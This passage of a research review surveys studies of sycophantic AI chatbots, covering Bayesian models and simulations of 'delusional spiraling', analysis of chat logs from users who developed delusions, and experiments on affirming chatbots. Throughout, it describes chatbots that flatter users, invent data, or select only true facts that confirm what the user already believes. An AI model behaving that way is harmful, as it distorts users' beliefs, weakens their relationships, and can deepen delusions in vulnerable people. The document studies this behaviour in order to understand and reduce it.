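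Now suppose the chatbot calls every method new. It would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and his confidence should stay at 10 per cent however many times it agrees. He did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong to count the chatbot's agreement as evidence.

A chatbot that flatters only half the time is harder to discount. If it answers like the colleague the other half, it agrees with 80 per cent of new methods and 70 per cent of old ones. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that his method is new by 80/70, or about 1.14, and ten agreements justify a 30 per cent belief that it is. Even 30 per cent is justified only if the ten agreements are separate judgements. If the chatbot formed one opinion and repeated it in ten different ways, he should count it once.

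Chatbots also supply examples and arguments, and these can mislead in the same way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who states a hypothesis and asks for evidence about it. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world, and after enough of them the user would settle on the truth, provided it was among the possibilities they were considering. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. The surveyor might ask for past landslides to test his method on and receive mostly ones the method would have predicted.

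Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average across many such users, beliefs do not move towards the truth. Across all the users, the examples match what their existing beliefs would lead them to expect, so gains in confidence for some offset losses for others. But each user who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis grows more confident in it. The proof assumes only that users mistake selected examples for a fair sample, not that they engage in wishful thinking.

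### A simulated user who trusts the chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies affect each other. The simulated user considers a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being right. In each round she states an opinion, which the simulation picks at random in proportion to her current belief. For example, if she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70 per cent of the time.

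The chatbot then receives two new pieces of data, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer, and reports one of them. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule and the next round begins. Because she assumes that the chatbot reports impartially, every message multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, as in the surveyor's case.

The parameter π is the probability that the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent data. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces of data at random. The chatbot doesn't favor any particular answer, so if the user changes her mind in the next round, a sycophantic reply supports her new opinion.

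Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted how many users ever reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. A user who starts at 50 per cent confidence needs twelve more messages for the false answer than against it to reach that level.

Users almost never became certain of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial. They did so significantly more often at π = 0.1, and the rate rose with π until it reached one half at π = 1. At that level the chatbot always validates users and gives them no information about the world, so they were as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

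Some of this effect could come from false statements in general rather than from sycophancy. To check, the researchers replaced the sycophantic replies with random claims that ignored the user's opinion. Random claims also led some users to false certainty, but less often than sycophantic replies did at every value of π above zero. Sycophantic replies have a stronger effect because the user's next message reflects the belief that the last reply strengthened.

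The user in these simulations never questions her assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and she has no other source of information. Someone who reasoned badly but soon started ignoring the chatbot would do better, so her ideal reasoning does not set an upper limit on how well people could resist, as Chandra and colleagues regard it. As a rough guide, the researchers cite a 2025 test that puts π between 50 and 70 per cent for leading models of the time. At such rates, a substantial share of ordinary users would become certain of false beliefs if they resembled the simulated one, but most people presumably discount what a chatbot tells them or check it elsewhere.

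### Truthful chatbots and warned users

To test whether stopping the chatbot from inventing things would help, Chandra and colleagues simulated a factual sycophant, which reports only true data but picks whichever piece best suits the user's opinion. False certainty became less common, but it still rose with π and was significantly above the rate for an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

Suppose a user in the simulation says that vaccines are dangerous when they are safe. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that points towards danger 40 per cent of the time. A factual sycophant chooses between two facts, so it can report one that points towards danger whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). Everything the user hears is true, but most of it supports her mistake. If the chatbot is fully sycophantic in this way, its average reply strengthens her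 belief once her confidence in the false answer passes about 71 per cent.

In the surveyor's case, a chatbot could truthfully list three landslides that his method would have predicted and leave out the thirty it would have missed. Checking each listed landslide would not help him, because the error is in which landslides the chatbot chose to list.

The other remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues gave the simulated user an accurate description of how a sycophantic chatbot works, but not the value of π, which measures how sycophantic this chatbot is. The user starts by treating every value as equally likely, and after each reply she revises both her answer to the question and her estimate of π.

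Warned users reached false certainty much less often. When the chatbot invented data, their rate of false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upwards because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. The surveyor could also have noticed the sycophancy, because a colleague who recognises 60 per cent of new methods would agree ten times in a row in only about 0.6 per cent of cases, even if the method were new. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because the chatbot sometimes passes on real information and the user cannot tell when.

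Combining the remedies worked less well than warning users alone. The factual sycophant misled warned users more often than the one that invented data, and the rate at which it did so was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically than fabrication. They compare the result to a finding in economics that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to seek can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

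Probability theory keeps the remaining danger small, however. Suppose a user starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave. On average across the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer in at most about one conversation in 99. The simulation's large effects therefore come from users who misunderstand the chatbot, although the paper's title suggests that ideal reasoning offers little protection. The paper argues that small increases still matter, because 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

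Real people may benefit less from a warning than the simulated user did. Chandra and colleagues mention the well-known cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. The paper also cites user studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable.

### Influence in real conversations

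*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real users and chatbots influence each other in this way. It analysed 390,447 messages from the donated chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one had mostly used GPT-5, while the models used by the other eight are unknown.

An AI model used as a judge flagged 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users' messages as appearing to endorse something impossible or highly implausible. The chatbots' higher rate does not show that they introduced these ideas, because they may have been elaborating at length on what users brought up.

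The statistical model estimates how earlier delusional messages change the odds that the next one is delusional. Influence can follow four routes: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. Every delusional message adds to a running total for its route, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn. Influence therefore accumulates when new delusional messages arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded. The researchers estimated a strength and a rate of decay for each route, and let the strengths and the starting odds differ between the 19 people.

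A simpler version, in which chatbots echo users but have no effect on them, fitted the data far worse than the full version (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The table converts the estimates into multipliers of the odds. Half-lives are measured in turns taken by the party being influenced.

| Route of influence | Effect of one delusional message on the next message | Half-life in turns | Average effect of all earlier messages |
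|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

For a typical person in the sample, one delusional message from the user raised the chance of a delusional reply from about 7 to 21 per cent. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the chance that the user's next message was delusional from about 5 to 8 per cent. But the user's influence faded so fast that after about two turns the chatbot's influence was stronger.

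The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest overall and lasted the longest. It raised the odds of a delusional statement more than sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, compared with 2.8 per cent of user messages in which the users' influence on themselves had an effect that large. A high level of the chatbots' influence on themselves still predicted a high level 17 chatbot messages later, while the users' influence on the chatbots stopped being predictive after four.

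Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as an exchange in which the chatbot mirrors the user and then reinforces the user's belief. They estimate that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain delusional talk. Self-contradiction may therefore not always be harmful, since a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion would have to contradict itself to stop. For this reason, the researchers want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. They did not model refusals or corrections, so their estimates can't show how such a recovery would affect the user.

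The analysis tests whether one party's messages help to predict the other's, beyond what the other's own history predicts. Causes should pass this test, but other things can too. If a conversation turns to a secret mission, both parties may keep producing delusional statements because that is now the subject. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations, so a persistent topic could look like influence, especially each party's influence on itself.

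The marking may also have created some of the pattern. The model judge was given the three preceding messages with each one it assessed, so a run of delusional messages could have made the next look delusional too. When three human raters checked the user messages it had marked, the majority view was that a third were wrongly marked. The marks also describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it or how much it upset them.

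All 19 people had severe experiences and chose to donate their logs to a study of harm, so the results cannot show how often conversations spiral or why most apparently do not. An experiment that could settle whether users and chatbots influence each other would be unethical, so these results are the best available evidence that they do, though they do not prove it.

### The clinical feedback-loop hypothesis

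Simulated users have no loneliness, illness or friends. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) adds these factors to the explanation. "Folie à deux" is a French term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the authors report similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics.

According to the hypothesis of bidirectional belief amplification, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it in a fluent, confident tone. The user becomes surer and says so, and the stronger statement becomes part of the context for later replies. Users also bring their own biases, including a preference for evidence that fits what they already think and a readiness to see a humanlike mind in a machine. As the chatbot comes to seem like a trusted companion, the user finds it harder to tell which replies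 deserve scepticism.

Isolation matters because it removes other sources of evidence. In the surveyor's case, if a geologist friend's doubts divided his odds by three, they would cancel nearly three of the chatbot's agreements. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it carries no risk of rejection. They then have fewer chances for reality testing, which here means checking an idea against other people's view of the world. Loneliness may also lead to longer conversations with the chatbot, so the isolation and the loop can reinforce each other.

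Psychosis could speed up this process, because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, a tendency psychiatrists call jumping to conclusions. If the surveyor gave each agreement a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1.5, four agreements would raise his confidence from 10 to 90 per cent.

As a demonstration, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already dated when their paper appeared. One copy played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, with varying degrees of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six characters, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. The rating of each side's message predicted the rating of the other side's next message, with coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.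 The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about human minds. It shows that a model can adapt to paranoid messages in an unhelpful way, although they had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia.

Critics have objected more to the name *folie à deux* than to the loop it describes. Augustin and colleagues accept the term only as a metaphor, because a chatbot holds no beliefs and neither party starts with a fully formed delusion to pass on. *Speaking to no one* notes that psychiatrists have largely abandoned the term as a diagnosis, but still uses it for a closed relationship that shuts out contradiction. Dohnány and colleagues take no position on what a chatbot believes, so the objection that it holds no beliefs does not undermine their mechanism.

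A more serious difficulty is that illness may come before heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who propose a similar cycle, consider it equally plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then worsens their condition. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little, write to a chatbot all night and develop grand ideas, and the logs would look much the same whether the chatbot had strengthened those ideas or only recorded them. Augustin and colleagues add that describing their own version of the spiral does not explain why it affects only a minority of users.

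Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that a delusion is simply a false belief held too firmly. They argue that psychosis alters a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others, and that the term "impaired reality testing" wrongly suggests a single faculty that is either on or off. They propose that long conversations with a chatbot could cause "existential drift", in which the user settles into a private world but still feels in touch with a common one because the chatbot always answers and agrees. This can happen without delusions. If they are right, a model that tracks only the probability of one statement would miss much of the change, though their account is as untested as the one they criticise.

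Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their own proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is. They also found little direct evidence for one part of it, the idea that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to persuade. In one study they cite, people's beliefs about a chatbot's intelligence predicted its influence better than their beliefs about its consciousness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes only seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six are conceptual and the other tested chatbots on simulated users. Much of the empirical evidence therefore comes from the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, which supports the loop itself more than the claims about isolation or illness, since it measured neither.

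### What a reversal should do to the belief

Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that changes sides when the user does, but they did not study what happens when a chatbot withdraws an earlier claim. Any account of how a rational user should respond to such a withdrawal is therefore an inference from the same arithmetic.

Suppose the surveyor has reached 86.5 per cent after ten agreements, and the chatbot now tells him that the method is standard. If he still treats it as an honest colleague giving one more opinion, he divides his odds by 1.5 and gets 81 per cent. A single retraction therefore lowers his confidence only slightly, and he would need ten to get back to where he began.

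But he can also learn something about the chatbot from a retraction that comes with no new facts. If he concludes that it would have praised any method, he should disregard all ten agreements and return to 10 per cent. Worthless praise alone is no reason to go lower, because a chatbot that praises every method will also praise good ones. Similarly, when the chatbot in the simulation was highly sycophantic, the warned users stayed close to their starting 50 per cent on average.

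Whether the retraction is evidence against the method depends on what led to it. If the surveyor had begun to express doubts, a chatbot that follows the user's latest attitude would have backed down whether or not the method was new, so the retraction deserves no more weight than the praise. If he was still enthusiastic, he should take it more seriously, because the chatbot contradicted him when flattery would have meant agreeing. In the simulation, a user who knew that the chatbot always picked the most flattering true fact should multiply the odds that her belief is true by only 1.31 after a supporting fact, but divide them by 2.25 after a contradicting one, because the chatbot contradicts her only when both of its facts do. A contradiction of that strength would lower the surveyor's estimate from 10 per cent to just under 5.

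He could avoid these calculations by checking the claim elsewhere. A textbook that describes the method would almost settle the question, however he had counted the praise. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the mathematical work with a model in which a user's belief can settle in either a true or a delusional state. Flattery helps keep it in the delusional state, but outside evidence can restore the true belief if strong and authentic enough.

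A real surveyor may not return to 10 per cent, even if he accepts that the praise was empty. By the fortieth message, he may have worked out his own arguments, drafted the letter and told his family. The praise led to all of this, but he still has the arguments after it is withdrawn, and he may no longer remember how unsure he was at the start. He may also have come to value what the belief gives him, which is a reason to look for faults in the retraction.

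He might decide that the praise was sincere and the company later forced the chatbot to deny it. He would then still count all ten agreements as evidence and give the retraction a likelihood ratio of 1, leaving him at 86.5 per cent. If his theory already includes powerful people who want to suppress the discovery, he would consider a denial more likely if the theory were true than if it were false, so the denial would make him more confident. This reasoning is consistent with Bayes' rule, which is a way to combine assumptions and not a test of whether they are sensible.

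Repeated reversals are even harder to fit into the arithmetic. If the chatbot praises the method, withdraws the praise, restores it and withdraws it again, a user who gives every reply equal weight ends up exactly as confident in the method as he was at the start. The arithmetic doesn't capture that he has had four conflicting answers and may now doubt his ability to judge any of them.

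## Experiments that exposed people to sycophantic chatbots

Experiments on people are needed to test whether they treat a chatbot's agreement as honest evidence, as a Bayesian model of its effects can assume. Researchers have run more than a dozen. In most, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became surer of themselves than people who talked to a critical one, and they usually liked the agreeable one better. The difference in certainty was smaller when the comparison was a neutral chatbot. Hardly any of the experiments measured whether participants felt worse.

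### Conflicts with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest effects in three experiments about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The experiments involved 2,405 American adults. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined being the person blamed for a conflict on a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an approving or a critical chatbot. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

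Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Approval made people feel more in the right by | Approval made people less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 2.07 points (62%) | 1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 1.55 points (43%) | 1.04 points (21%) |
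| Own conflict, live chat | 1.03 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants whom the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whom it had approved of. People also trusted the approving replies 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for similar advice. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

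The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply, while others knew it came from a machine. The first group trusted the reply more, but approval swayed both groups about equally. People who thought the adviser was objective were swayed most.

The weakness of these experiments is that they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore come from approval making people more sure, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

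Another experiment suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less after one conversation. Ibrahim's questions differed slightly from Cheng's, and if people do hear neutral replies as mild approval, comparing against a neutral chatbot will understate the effect of approval.

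### Slanted evidence and warm praise

A sycophantic chatbot can offer one-sided evidence, praise, or both. Two sets of experiments indicate that one-sided evidence changes beliefs more than praise does.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on brief political conversations, with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were about it, then talked to GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot validated their view, another questioned it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration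 and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's position and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment.

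Batista and Griffiths tested how slanted examples affect people solving a puzzle with a correct answer. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot, GPT-5.1, gave them another sequence. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "numbers rising by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess would show 8-10-12, and one instructed to disconfirm it would show 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule, but only 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow.

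| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, within the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To disconfirm the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 behaved much like the chatbot instructed to confirm. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For confidence, Cohen's d was 0.87 between ordinary GPT-5.1 and the disconfirming version, and 1.92 between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences.

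The results on finding the rule are less secure. Random sequences clearly did better than the ordinary chatbot, but the disconfirming version did so only narrowly (p = .043 on a one-sided test), and its advantage over the confirming version could be due to chance. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 per cent of the random group leaving before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the confirming group. Repeated failed guesses may have frustrated them, but they were not asked why they left.

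A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct but had no guidance on which sequences to pick. In this group, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule, twice the rate for ordinary GPT-5.1, though Batista and Griffiths do not report a direct test of that difference. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. These results suggest that a list of landslides that fit the surveyor's method would mislead him more than being called brilliant. The praise might still matter by bringing him back for another list.

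In one large experiment, by contrast, advice from a sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The model measurably flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Most of the experts in an accompanying survey failed to predict the effect of the advice. Perhaps even slanted advice contains considerations that people had not thought of. If so, a sycophantic adviser could leave someone better informed than no adviser, but worse informed than an impartial one.

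### What users notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates debug two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. On average, students achieved 49.3 per cent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 per cent with the highly sycophantic one. The 4.8 per cent result was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

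The difference came from how the chatbots handled mistaken ideas. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on them to a similar extent, but the sycophantic one confirmed the misconceptions, and students then spent their time on useless fixes. Frequent users of language models were harmed less. The sample was small and the set-up somewhat artificial, because a hidden step compared each question with the solutions and told both chatbots what the student had got wrong, which is help that few everyday chatbots have. The experiment therefore measures the harm done when a chatbot has the relevant correction available and agrees anyway.

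Only seven of the 24 students noticed a difference related to agreeableness. Five noticed something else, such as formatting, and twelve noticed nothing. The students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness, reliability, or enjoyment. Some students attributed the difference to themselves. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Of the findings in these experiments, this is the closest to the self-doubt that some distressed users describe, but Bo and colleagues did not measure whether it upset anyone.

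Half of the students also recalled everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, which was one way these students had learned to recognise sycophancy. A few had come to treat an upbeat tone as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is an attempt to measure what people perceive. Rehani and colleagues started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to rate alike, to reduce them to eight. In three samples totalling 877 people, each participant read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each statement. The eight that remain fall into three groups:

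- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and did not disagree or question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

In the sample that established the scale, people rated chatbots instructed to flatter and agree as far more sycophantic than those instructed to challenge (d = 2.32). But trust varied across the three groups of behaviour. In the two later samples, readers who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. A single sycophancy score hides these differences because the positive and negative reactions largely cancel out.

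These raters were judging other people's conversations. Cheng's participants, who received the approval themselves, trusted it more, and flattery plausibly looks worse from outside. The scale also does not measure whether the agreement was deserved. A chatbot that rightly backed a user against a bullying manager would score high on uncritical agreement. The scale therefore measures how agreeable a chatbot seems, which is only part of sycophancy.

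### Three weeks of affirming advice

Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated conversations, because a single one poorly represents the experience of someone who confides in a chatbot most evenings. They recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the census in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. The people with chatbots were assigned 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long, and 84.3 per cent completed all 12.

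Participants chose one of 16 topics for each conversation. The researchers designed the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the affirming chatbot to agree with users and support their views. The model tends to agree even without such instructions, so they used a second pass to remove validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's draft replies. The challenging chatbot also received a hidden exchange in which a user asks it to point out flaws and contradictions.

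The first of three shorter preliminary studies surveyed 228 people, who said they wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from people close to them than from AI. Yet when 391 others discussed a personal situation with a chatbot, they got more of both from the affirming version than from the neutral one (d = 0.54 and 0.73). In a third group of 592, people who had just talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26).

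People who used the affirming chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one did, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more willing to act on the advice. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

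People who used the affirming chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their contact with real people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the affirming chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others (d = −0.03). The researchers had registered the satisfaction outcome in advance as exploratory, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

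The researchers' explanation is that other people seemed less understanding compared with the affirming chatbot. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the affirming group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounts for 41 per cent of the loss of satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could randomise only which chatbot people had, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both changes.

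The trial also found no effect on several outcomes where earlier work would predict one. The affirming chatbot did not make people less intellectually humble (d = 0.01) or significantly more likely to rate themselves above average (d = 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found higher self-ratings after brief political chats. Users of the affirming chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Certainty did not rise in any group over the three weeks. The difference in certainty in these conversations therefore seems to come from being challenged, and Cheng's critical chatbot may have had the same effect.

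The trial counts against the idea that frequent affirmation makes people more certain in general. It does not rule out that long use can strengthen a particular belief, because the chat history was reset after every conversation. The chatbot began each of the 12 sessions with no record of what the user had said or what it had endorsed, so the trial resembled 12 short conversations more than one long one. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbots' own earlier statements were the most lasting influence on their later ones, and the resets removed that influence every other day. Because there were 16 topics, participants also did not have to return to the same belief.

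In a final experiment, 500 participants talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot, without labels and in random order, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming one. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a longer randomised trial that lasted four weeks. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They varied the mode of interaction, such as text or voice, and the kind of conversation. They did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with users, so the trial is only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

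According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. Because the amount of use was not randomised, this association does not show that heavier use caused these problems, and lonely people may chat more. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same difficulty about surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

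### What the experiments imply for distress

Researchers who study agreement have mostly recorded what people believed, intended or preferred. Few of their outcomes come close to distress.

| Experiments | People | Exposure to the chatbot | Closest outcome to distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | One reply, or a chat of eight rounds | None reported |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | One brief conversation | Enjoyment |
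| Batista and Griffiths | 557 | Three rounds, with a median of 5.4 minutes for the whole study | None reported |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 | 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot | Enjoyment |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, main trial | 1,364 | 12 conversations over three weeks | Mood after each conversation, and affective well-being |

None of these experiments reports an effect on anxiety, confusion or the strength of a delusion, and no randomised study from 2026 appears to have measured these outcomes directly. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) counts anxiety and delusions in 185 reports of people's experiences, but without random assignment.

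The best direct evidence is therefore the measure of affective well-being in the three-week trial, on which people who used the affirming chatbot scored no worse than those who used the neutral or challenging one. This makes it unlikely that a few weeks of flattering advice noticeably lowers the average adult's mood, but it does not rule out distress that begins only when someone stops believing something flattering.

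Rare events are also hard to detect from averages. Suppose that affirmation caused a mental health crisis in one user in a thousand over three weeks, an alarming rate for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the trial's four groups were of equal size, each had about 341 people, and the affirming group would have had a 29 per cent chance of including even one such crisis. The researchers could not have distinguished a single case from coincidence.

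The people at greatest risk were probably missing too. Most of the larger samples came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and someone in the early stages of mania is unlikely to complete a dozen scheduled sessions and pass the attention checks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their data support this for feeling in the right after a quarrel, but do not show that almost anyone could become delusional. In the three-week trial, people with weaker social ties were no more affected than others, which is mild evidence against the idea that isolation makes users more susceptible. But the trial measured advice-seeking and satisfaction, and its participants were not the isolated patients Dohnány and colleagues had in mind.

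Ethical concerns further narrow the range of these experiments. Cheng and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint that they asked people to recall fairly low-stakes conflicts to minimize distress. This was the right decision, but it means that the absence of distress in such a study is partly due to its design.

Sycophancy could still lead to distress more slowly, through several steps. A user who feels justified may not apologise and may lose a friend. A student may fail at a task and blame their own questions. A person who finds friends slightly less satisfying may see less of them over several years. Each experiment stopped at the first step, so nobody knows how often the later ones follow.

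The experiments also never had a chatbot praise someone's idea for several sessions and then take the praise back. Any of these studies would have ended before the surveyor reached his fortieth message, while he was still pleased with his method.

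## How people react when a chatbot corrects or contradicts itself

Other researchers have studied how people react when a chatbot's answers change, but most measured whether people still trusted the chatbot or followed its advice. The clearest signs of distress come from users whose familiar chatbot changed after an update, which is different from a chatbot reversing its answer.

### When a chatbot corrects its own mistake

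Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and mentioned a fondness for Italian food. Partway through, Drew said something false about health. The claims were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, made more small talk and then received a correction.

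The researchers randomly assigned the correction to come from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry that posed as an expert, or from a web page. Drew restated the claim, asked for the user's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the user to reflect. The table gives average results on seven-point scales.

| Who corrected the error | Trust in Drew | Drew's perceived expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
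|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

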